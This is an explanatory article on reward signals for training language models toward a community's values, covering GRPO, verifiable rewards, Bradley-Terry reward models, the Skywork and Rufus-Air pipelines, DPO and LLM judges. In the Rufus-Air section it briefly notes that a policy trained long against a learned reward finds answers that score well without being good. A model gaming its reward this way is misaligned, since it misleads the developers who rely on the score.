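# Rewarding values in open reinforcement learning: reward models, LLM judges and community-built reward signals

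## Why values cannot be marked like a mathematics answer

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a scorer outside the model gives it a number, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, in most cases, to imitate sample answers. It has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where an ordinary computer program can score the answers.

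A country or a religious community may want to use the same method to train a model that respects its own values. Outsiders can try this because several developers now publish their models for anyone to retrain, and the makers of Apertus, a Swiss model, are among those who have tried. The difficulty is scoring the answers. People could mark them, but not at the pace of training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a mathematics model, reports using about 144,000 training questions and sampling 64 answers to each, so a single pass requires about nine million scores. In practice a second model usually marks the answers, and training pushes the first model toward whatever the second scores highly.

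### One round of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score each answer gets its reward. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes the training loop. The software draws a prompt from a collection. The policy writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each token at random according to its current probabilities, so the same prompt can yield quite different answers. The scorer gives each answer a reward. The software uses the rewards to compute each answer's advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the policy's average. It then changes the policy's parameters a little and starts again. A run can repeat this loop thousands of times or many more.

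The change to the parameters has a simple form:

change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log-probability of the answer

The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, a negative advantage moves them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage sets how strong the update is. Nothing else about the answer's quality enters the calculation, so the policy receives a low mark without the scorer's reason for it, however good.

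Most versions of the loop also penalize the policy when its probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning began. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty for each token is the frozen copy's probability divided by the policy's, minus the natural logarithm of that ratio, minus one, all multiplied by 0.04. If the copy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.4, the penalty is about 0.008. These small penalties add up over a long answer and keep the policy near text that the original model might have written. They limit how much a bad reward can change the policy, but they do not improve the reward.

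Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) dropped the KL penalty when training the Allen Institute for AI's model family described in *Olmo 3*, and found that training neither became unstable nor over-optimised the reward. But programs computed the reward for about four fifths of their prompts, so this is weak evidence about runs in which every reward is a judgement about values.

### What a group average does to a score

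The advantage depends on knowing what an average answer to the prompt would have earned. PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains an additional model to estimate this, typically one about as large as the policy itself. DeepSeek's researchers replaced that model with a plain average. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes

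advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. The saving in memory is large, and GRPO and its variants have become common in open training.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to each of two prompts. The first prompt asks for the remainder when 2 to the power of 10 is divided by 7. The answer is 2, so a program can compare the policy's final line with it and return 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. The second prompt comes from someone whose father has dementia and keeps asking where his wife is. She died two years ago, and the person wants to know what to tell him. A language model judges each answer to this prompt and gives it a mark out of 9.

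| Prompt | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder, checked by a program | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Father with dementia, marked by a judge | 7, 7, 8, 6 | 7 | 0.71 | 0, 0, +1.41, −1.41 |

The judge rated all four answers about the father as decent, and the best scored only one point above the average. After the division, that point pushes the policy 1.41 times as hard as a correct mathematics answer does. A small change, such as a differently worded prompt, might have swapped the 8 and the 6, which would have pushed the policy just as hard in the opposite direction.

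The exact figures depend on conventions. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related algorithm, notes that the estimate varies with the size of the group and with the formula the software uses for the standard deviation. The table divides by the number of answers. Dividing by one less, as many statistics packages do, gives 0.87 and 1.22, and the ratio between them is the same. Putting the judge's marks on a scale from 0 to 1 would not help either, because the division cancels any change of scale. A correct answer can also earn more than +1. If only one of the four remainders had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73. In every case the formula discards the absolute size of the differences, so the results no longer show that the judge saw hardly any difference between the answers.

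Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the same effect in mathematics, where questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong have a small spread of rewards and therefore produce larger advantages. A rare success on a hard mathematics question may well justify a large update, but this is much harder to justify when the scorer is noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread sets a minimum on the random error of each update, and that this minimum rises as the spread of rewards on a prompt shrinks. This is one reason some developers, including the Olmo team, leave the division out.

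If a judge scores every answer one point too high, the group mean also rises by one point and the advantages don't change. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows this by writing each observed score as a true reward plus an error. Only the difference between an answer's error and the group's average error affects the advantages. When that difference is comparable to the true gap between answers, it can turn a positive advantage into a negative one. Purely random errors also tend to cancel over many prompts, though they slow learning. Errors that always favour the same kind of answer do not cancel, and the policy will learn to produce that kind of answer.

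### Rewards that a program can compute

The remainder problem has none of this noise, because the program returns the same verdict on the same answer every time. Researchers call this kind of reward verifiable, and they call training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) draws the usual contrast between RLVR, which relies on deterministic checks, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on a reward model. A reward model learns from human comparisons to output a score for any answer. The verifier is whatever judges the answers during training, whether a program or a model.

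Ettinger and colleagues used programs to score answers to mathematics problems, coding problems and instructions about form. For mathematics, their verifier tidies up the policy's final answer and uses an algebra package to test whether it equals the reference answer. For code, it runs the policy's program against test cases. The team tried rewarding the share of tests passed and also tried giving a reward only when every test passed. For instructions about form, small functions check each constraint in the prompt and return 1 only if the answer meets all of them. General conversation has no such functions, so the team used a language model as judge.

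A verifiable reward can still be wrong. A test suite may miss a bug, and an answer checker will accept a right number reached by bad reasoning. A language model wrote some of the Olmo team's test cases, and the team discarded those that failed when run against the model-written solutions. But people can find such mistakes by reworking the problem, and they need to correct each one in the program only once.

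A program could check that an answer to the question about the father is in German, stays under 200 words and contains no insulting terms from a list. A community might reasonably want all of that, but it cares mostly about the advice, and these checks cover only the wording. An answer could pass every check and still give heartless advice in polite language. The list of insulting terms would also fail an answer that quoted an insult to warn against it.

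### No answer key

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difficulty to the number of qualities that matter at once. A mathematics answer can be marked by checking its final line or running a test suite. The quality of an answer to an open medical question depends on whether it is correct, complete, relevant and safe, and an answer can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. With values, writing the answer key is also difficult.

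Suppose a community has a charter, a written set of principles for the model's behaviour, that asks for honesty and kindness. A prompt concerns a widowed father who believes his wife is still alive, and one sampled answer suggests asking him what he remembers about her and letting the conversation drift to their wedding. The answer asserts nothing false, but it leaves his belief in place. Readers who take honesty to mean never stating a falsehood will pass it, while those who take it to mean never leaving someone with a false belief will fail it. Both are using the word in an ordinary sense. The community could add a definition, but the words in that definition would also need interpreting, and readers would have to apply them to different situations, such as a prompt about a surgeon or a job reference.

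Another sampled answer advises gently telling him the truth each time he asks. This is honest, but it may put the man through fresh grief several times a day, so the charter's principles of honesty and kindness conflict. Ranking honesty above kindness would settle this prompt, but it would also require telling the truth in cases where almost everyone would find it cruel. Weights are more flexible than a ranking, but somebody has to choose them, and no outside fact shows that 0.6 for honesty is right and 0.5 is wrong.

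Members of a community also do not all agree. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, point out that ethical standards may come from an individual's own values or from the norms of an institution or society. A daughter and her father's care home could hold different views on this question. Averaging their scores hides the disagreement. A reward of 7 might mean that everybody found the answer fairly good, or that half the community gave it 9 and the other half 5, and the training software treats the two cases alike. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* adds that a judge weighing several parties' interests introduces the most noise where those interests differ most. The reward is therefore least reliable on the prompts where a community most needs it.

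Teachers mark ethics essays every year and experienced markers often agree, which is the reason to think a reward for values might work at all. But these marks are harder to check than marks in mathematics. If two markers disagree about the answer to a division problem, a third person can do the division, but if they disagree about an ethics essay, a third person can only add another judgement. A community can still create a target for training by voting or appointing a panel. That target records what those people judged on those examples, and the score for every new answer is an extrapolation from them.

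### Programming a moral reward

There are settings in which a program can compute a moral reward, provided someone first shrinks the moral question until a formula fits it. The clearest worked case is by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They trained Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google, to play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs, and the sum that the researchers used as a utilitarian reward, were these:

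| Model's move | Opponent's move | Model's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A selfish player should always defect, since that earns one point more whatever the opponent does. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating earns two points more in either case. The researchers also wrote a deontological reward, one based on a duty instead of on consequences. It takes away 3 points whenever the model defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and is zero otherwise. In every version, the model lost 6 points for an output that was not a legal move, so it also had to learn the output format.

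This design uses no judge, so anyone can read the rule, recompute every reward and dispute the choice of 3. The team trained the models with PPO for 1,000 episodes and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The opponents were a program that copies the other player's last move and a second language model in training. The models learned the strategies that the rewards favoured, and moral rewards could also undo selfish play that a model had learned earlier.

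Some of the strategies the models learned carried over to four other two-player games with payoff tables. But when the researchers removed the payoffs from the prompt, the models' choices became nearly random, and when they swapped the labels for the two moves, the morally trained models looked worse. So at least part of what the models learned was probably a preference for a particular label.

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 study, took the transfer further. It trained a model only on numerical games with no moral language, then tested it in unrelated interactive environments, where harmful actions fell by up to 35%. The improvement appeared only after training on public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, and only when the difficulty of the games suited the model's ability. Two-player games of reciprocity, the kind used in the earlier experiments,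 did not produce it. The result is surprising given how little the games had to do with the tests, but it concerns a general disposition to avoid harm and gives little guidance on how to build in the particular values of one community.

Researchers have also used written dilemmas instead of games. *MoralReason* (2025) used GRPO to train models toward one named ethical theory at a time and tested them on dilemmas unlike those in training. The score for agreement with utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do, remained unsolved. This order roughly fits the idea that success depends on how easily a theory can be turned into a rule, but three theories are too few to establish this. Even a model that reliably reasons like a utilitarian is useful only to a community that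 has already agreed on utilitarianism.

*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant et al., 2025) concedes much of this. It lists the weaknesses of programmed moral rewards as simplicity, inflexibility and an inability to adapt to the preferences of diverse users, and it proposes combining such rewards with learned reward models. The programmed rewards would supply a transparent foundation and the learned models would cover the rest, which for most communities is nearly everything, including the widower's case.

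### What an outside group can change

Whether a community can use its own reward in training depends on what the model's developer has published. Developers of open-weight models release the final parameters, while developers of fully open models also release the training data, code and intermediate versions. Ettinger and colleagues count Marin, Apertus and their own Olmo 3 as fully open.

A group needs only open weights to run the loop described above. It can download the model, write prompts, supply any reward it likes and train, but it cannot inspect or undo the model's earlier training. Some developers withhold even the base model, the version before any training on how to answer. The Olmo report gives Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model, as an example. A community that builds on such a model starts with manners and opinions that another organisation has already shaped.

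With a fully open model, the group can step in earlier. It can remove or replace the sample answers and human comparisons that the developer used, restart from an intermediate version, or trace a troubling answer back to the texts behind it. Repeating the whole training process is expensive. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end GPUs, at a cost the team puts at $2.75 million. Roughly 47 of those days went on the base model. The later stages, including reinforcement learning, took the remaining nine, so a community with limited money will almost always start with those stages.

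Free software is available for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team used Open Instruct, which it publishes, and the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments used TRL, a library from the company Hugging Face. Two other open options are verl and OpenRLHF.

Access to the training data also helps show whether a reward worked. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when a model's undisclosed training data already contains the test questions, a spurious reward, one unrelated to the quality of the answer, can raise test scores as much as a genuine one. In mathematics, a careful team can check for this by writing new problems. When a community trains an open-weight model on its charter and the answers improve, it is harder to tell whether the reward taught the model anything or whether almost any further training would have brought out what the model had already learned.

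## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Reward models remain a common way to score qualities that no program can check. Developers make one by retraining a language model on human comparisons, so that it outputs a number instead of text.

### From comparisons to a score

The work starts with comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. For example, the answers could be the two pieces of advice about the widowed father, to talk about the wedding or to tell him the truth each time. Choosing is easier than scoring, because one person's 7 may be another's 5 even when both agree on which answer is better. The dataset records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but usually not the annotator's reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating these records as ground truth. Annotators judge under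 instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry, and some will prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

Next, the developers replace the last layer of an existing language model. This layer normally converts the model's internal state, a list of numbers, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The new layer, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, is a weighted sum that converts the state into a single number. It uses the state at the answer's final token, when the model has processed the whole prompt and answer. In a typical reward model with eight billion parameters, the new layer has only 4,096 weights. The rest come from the language model and can carry over some of its values, a problem that *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines in ten open reward models. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the model and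 generates no text, which limits the computation needed when a training run requires millions of scores.

The new layer's weights start out arbitrary, so the scores mean nothing until training fits them to the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects scores to choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The training software then computes a loss for each pair, a number that it tries to make small:

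loss = −ln(predicted probability of the annotator's choice)

| Score gap between A and B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

If response A scores 2 points higher than response B, the model therefore predicts an 88% chance that the annotator prefers A. Training barely changes the scores if the annotator did choose A, but if the annotator chose B, the correction is about seven times as strong and narrows the gap.

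Suppose 100 members of a community compare the same two answers and 88 of them prefer A. The average loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is about 2, whether those 88 felt strongly or hardly cared. If the members split evenly, the best gap is zero, the same as for two answers that everyone finds equally good. From these comparisons, the reward model can learn how many people preferred an answer but not how much the choice mattered to them.

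In practice, disagreement between annotators can do more damage than a gap of zero. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments in which reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to pick up superficial cues such as text formatting. The paper calls these findings under-studied, but they are plausible, because if annotators contradict each other on substance, formatting may be the most consistent pattern left in the data.

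*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other limits of the formula. It doesn't allow for ties. If people prefer A to B and B to C, the scores must also put A above C, although people sometimes prefer C to A. The formula also reduces every quality of an answer to a single number. If annotators cared about both honesty and kindness, the reward model will trade one against the other at a rate that their choices implied but nobody explicitly set.

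### Scores without a shared zero

The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. If a reward model gives two answers to the same prompt scores of 3 and 1, adding 100 to both leaves the loss unchanged. The added amount can differ from one prompt to the next, so the training objective does not make a 5 on one prompt equal to a 5 on another, or make zero the border between good and bad answers.

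In an example from the instructions that Skywork, a Chinese AI company, publishes with its reward models, the correct answer to a word problem about sharing apples scores 23.0 and an incorrect one scores 3.59. Taken as a probability, the gap implies that people would choose the incorrect answer about once in 270 million comparisons. Gaps this large show which answer the model ranks higher, but they aren't reliable as probabilities.

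The lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect GRPO, because an amount added to every score in a group cancels out. It matters when a developer sets one minimum score for all prompts or picks the highest-scoring answers from a large collection for training. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested the second use with six open reward models on answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30% of answers with the highest scores gave an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate answers, left the ranking within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

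So the raw scores do carry some information across prompts, even though the training objective doesn't require it. The same network scores answers to every prompt, and it probably applies what it learned about good answers to one prompt when it scores answers to another. Developers who need comparable scores have better options than relying on this. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models to match the average human rating for each prompt, the models selected better answers, but this method requires ratings as well as comparisons. Another option is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, under simple statistical assumptions, such pairs differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt, and so should be easier to label. That may hold for general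 helpfulness, but it is less clear how an annotator should choose between good advice about dementia and a good job reference.

### The open models and their data

Researchers in late 2026 still use a fairly small set of open reward models, many from 2024 and 2025. The table combines descriptions from Liu and colleagues, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) and *SteerRM* (2026).

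| Reward model | Built on | Trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 | 26 million selected pairs |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 | 80,000 pairs |
| Tülu 3 8B reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1, after the institute's own fine-tuning | A mix of public, synthetic and human-made pairs |
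| InternLM2-Reward, with 1.8, 7 or 20 billion parameters | InternLM2 | 2.4 million unpublished pairs, some labelled by people and some made with AI |

Many leading reward models are closely related, so there is less choice among them than their number suggests. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

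The public preference datasets differ more, above all in who did the choosing.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | 161,000 training pairs | Annotators judging chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 pairs | Votes by Reddit users in 18 forums |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, from NVIDIA | More than 40,000 samples | Annotators judging answers on science, coding and multilingual tasks, among others |
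| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 pairs in one version | Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots |
| OpenAssistant Conversations | 461,292 ratings of 161,443 messages | Contributors writing and rating messages in 35 languages |

Some of these datasets are old by the field's standards but still in use. In November 2026, *Human or Synthetic?* used HH-RLHF, which dates from 2022, alongside the Stanford set and HelpSteer3 as its source of human judgements about helpfulness. The same month, *RightDiff* used the 80,000 pairs behind the earlier Skywork model to train a new model.

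"Human preferences" are sometimes inferred indirectly. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the Stanford researchers looked for pairs of comments on the same Reddit post in which the later comment had the higher score. Because a later comment has had less time to collect votes, they inferred that readers preferred it. This gave them hundreds of thousands of free labels without asking anyone to compare two answers, but the labels record what appealed to the readers of particular forums. In other datasets, a language model chose the preferred answers. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) describes one of these, Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers with preferences supplied by GPT-4.

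A group that trains on the choices of these annotators, voters and website visitors adopts the judgements of whoever took part, under instructions that a company or a website wrote. Nobody chose the participants to represent a community. A few projects, including PRISM and Community Alignment, do record who each rater is and seek out cultural variety. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares these two.

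Licences narrow the choice further. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states that its dataset has a permissive licence, which allows commercial reuse with credit. For training after the initial stage, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus*, excluded datasets whose licences forbid commercial use or require derived works to carry the same licence, and they name Reddit as one source they left out. A group with the same rules could not use the Stanford set.

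### How Skywork selected 26 million pairs

To build Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong general reward model, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. In more than 99% of the pairs, a language model had written the prompt, the answers or both.

The team trained one reward model on each popular open dataset and another on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. Because adding more data was not enough, the team used a two-stage process to work out which labels to trust.

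People took part only in the first stage, where annotators checked pairs under a detailed protocol. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled many more pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. They then searched the collection for pairs resembling those the model got wrong and had the language models label them. Eight rounds of this produced roughly a million pairs.

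Software then filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The team trained a separate reward model only on pairs that people had checked. The main filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and also with either the LLM judges or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. About 26 million pairs remained. Many of the discarded labels seem to have been backwards. When the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the discarded pairs and trained on those too, benchmark scores rose again. Skywork offers the resulting model as an experimental version.

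The small human contribution mattered a great deal. In a test on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4. With written criteria for each pair they raised it by 1.1, and with the full protocol, including search and AI tools, by 3.2. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. A community could afford that, and the result suggests that it should spend money on careful instructions before paying for more labels.

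But those annotators did a different job from the one a community would need. They applied criteria that a language model had drafted for each pair, instead of recording their own preferences. They prioritised pairs that looked objective and uncontroversial, and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. More than 95% of the pairs are in English. The labels are also less stable on subjective pairs. When people without AI tools relabelled a set of human-checked pairs, they matched the original label 76% of the time on subjective pairs, compared with 81% on objective ones. The widower's case is subjective and arguably controversial, so it resembles the pairs this process was least likely to keep.

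Skywork built four of its published models on Qwen3 and released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. The versions built on Llama follow Meta's own licences. A group could start from a Qwen3 version and continue training it on its own comparisons, but it would inherit what the model had already learned from the 26 million pairs.

### Rufus-Air's final stage

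In *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026), Amazon researchers trained the open-weight base model GLM-4.5-Air in eight stages, using public data and no new human annotation. The last stage was reinforcement learning against one of these reward models. The researchers call this stage RLHF, even though no person scored anything during it.

The team put this stage last because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a program that checks mathematics or code. The longer a policy trains against a learned reward, the more chances it has to find answers that score well without being good. They included the stage because earlier ones had made the model's answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful, and because none of those stages had checked whether the final answer was harmful or incoherent.

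The reward came from the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2. For answers over a length limit, the team subtracted a penalty proportional to length, but only when the raw score was positive. This condition could matter because training on comparisons doesn't fix a zero point for the scores. If all the policy's answers to a prompt score below zero, the penalty never applies, so the policy has no direct incentive to be brief.

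The researchers considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. They removed pairs with missing, empty or otherwise defective answers and scored the rest with the Skywork model.

| Dataset | Pairs left after filtering | Average score of preferred answers | Average score of rejected answers | Average length of preferred answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 of 84,402 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
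| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 of 38,459 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 of 112,052 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

The scores have no shared zero point, so the table does not show that Arena's answers are better than HH-RLHF's. The score gap between preferred and rejected answers is more informative. It is widest for HelpSteer3, so one might expect HelpSteer3 to be the best source of prompts for this reward model.

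During training on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. Chang and colleagues conclude that the reward model could not reliably score answers to these complex prompts. Choosing between two answers from a dataset is evidently easier than ranking a group of new answers from one policy, which may differ much less.

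Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts also failed. It noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following, so the team filtered out the defective examples. Prompts with detailed instructions or tasks for agents were unsuitable too, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer had met all the constraints. A charter with many specific conditions could run into the same problem.

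Chang and colleagues chose the 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts and trained with GRPO. They discarded the dataset's answers and preference labels at this point, so human judgement influenced the policy only through the Skywork model. They measured the effect on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. The figures are the percentage of comparisons won against an early version of GPT-4.

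| Arena-Hard v2 | Before the final stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 |
| Creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 |

Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored during the run, which covered mathematics and instruction following, moved by no more than 1.3 points. However, the finished model scored lower in creative writing than the official GLM-4.5-Air release, which scored 60.3. The researchers say they have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

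An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided the winner of each comparison, so the gains show that training against one model's scores produced answers that another model rated higher. This is some evidence of improvement, since the policy never trained against Claude's verdicts, but two models can both score an answer highly when people would not. The team also tracked the Skywork score on Arena-Hard prompts during the run, so the benchmark was not wholly separate from development. Harmlessness was one of the aims of the stage, but none of the reported benchmarks tests for it.

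### Training without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy on comparisons directly. It relies on a piece of algebra. If a policy has the highest possible reward after paying a KL penalty of strength β, then for every answer

reward = β × ln(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is very hard to compute, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. DPO therefore relies on the same lack of a fixed zero point that causes trouble elsewhere. It puts the rest of the expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward model's scores, then adjusts the policy until its probabilities fit the annotators' choices. In effect, this makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones,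 measured against the starting model.

A small group can train this way with only its comparisons, the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy does not have to generate new answers during training, and no second model has to score them, which saves considerable computation. The group also has fewer settings to get wrong.

The main drawback of DPO is that the policy gets no feedback on its own answers. The comparisons may cover answers from other models, and a fixed dataset can't provide feedback on a new bad habit that the policy develops during training. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would act on the policy's own answers. The group also gives up a separate scorer that its members could test before training the policy, and correct if they disagreed with how it ranked the answers about the father. A DPO-trained policy can serve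 as a scorer through the formula above, but only after the training that the group would have wanted to check the scorer for.

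## Language models as judges, with and without rubrics

A community without comparisons to train a reward model on can describe what it wants to an existing language model and have that model, called an LLM judge, grade the answers. The community can change what the judge rewards by editing the prompt, which can include a whole charter, as the one written by the developers of Apertus did. The judge also has biases from its own training, which the prompt may not override.

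### From a prompt to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a typical pointwise prompt as a baseline. The judge receives a question and one answer, and rates the answer with a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). Software then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

Whole numbers are coarse. If the judge gives 7 to all four answers about the widowed father, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. But the judge has more information than the 7 conveys, because before writing a score it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including each digit. Suppose the probabilities for two answers are these:

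| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about the wedding | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 |
| Tell him the truth each time | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 |

The average is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. It can distinguish two answers that have the same most likely score, an advantage that *TrustJudge* (2025) derives formally. In experiments in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the average consistently beat the most likely score, whether the judge scored single answers, compared pairs or ranked whole lists. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that averaging usually helped, but that the best range of scores varied by judge and dataset. A group would therefore have to try several ranges on its own prompts.

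Averaging requires no extra calls to the judge, only access to its token probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model has. It is less useful when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that written reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one score, and that omitting it often improved the judgements. Omitting it is a drawback for a community whose members want to read why an answer lost marks.

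In pairwise judging, a language model decides which of two answers is better. Software can turn these verdicts into rewards by having the judge compare every pair of answers in a group and using each answer's share of wins as its reward. This avoids having to define what a score of 7 means, but the number of calls to the judge grows roughly with the square of the group size. Many developers also run each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges can favour an answer because of its position.

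A judge can also compare each answer with a reference answer written by a person or a stronger model. For the question about the father, experienced carers could write a reply whose tone would be hard to describe in instructions. But the judge may reward similarity to that reply and mark down a different one that the same carers would have liked just as much.

| Format | Calls to score 16 answers to one prompt |
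|---|---|
| Pointwise, with or without averaging | 16 |
| Pointwise, against a reference answer | 16, after someone has written the reference |
| Pairwise, every pair once | 120 |
| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | 240 |
| Eight written criteria, each checked separately | 128 |
| Eight written criteria, all in one call | 16 |

The compute needed also depends on the length of each call. A judge that returns only a number generates a few tokens, one that explains its score may generate hundreds, and a reward model generates none.

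### Olmo 3's judge for general chat

Ettinger and colleagues used pointwise judging for the part of Olmo 3's training that programs could not score. Their judge was Qwen3 32B with its extended reasoning switched off. They prompted it to assess impartially each answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, level of detail and adherence to the user's instructions. The judge wrote a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10, which the software rescaled. Where a reference answer existed, the prompt included it, with a note that any valid variation could earn full marks.

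General chat made up about 20% (21,387 of 104,869) of the prompts for the reasoning models and about 29% (49,950 of 171,950) of those for the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning. The chat prompts came from an earlier instruction dataset, real conversations with chatbots and college-level exam questions. The real conversations contained so much role-play that the team capped each fictional character at ten appearances.

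The team measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which another LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The figures are the percentages of comparisons the model won, corrected for answer length.

| Model | After imitating sample answers | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
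| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, trained for longer | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Both large models got worse at chat during the only stage that rewarded chat directly. The reasoning model lost another five points on chat when the team extended the run from 750 to 2,300 steps, although it improved at mathematics and instruction following. These drops are much larger than the benchmark's usual variation of about 1.2 points between runs.

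The judged reward may still have helped keep chat quality from falling further. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B model only on instructions about form, its instruction following improved but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on the full mix kept both high, and the team credits the judge with keeping the chat answers well formed. But the full mix also added mathematics and code, so the comparison does not isolate the judge's effect.

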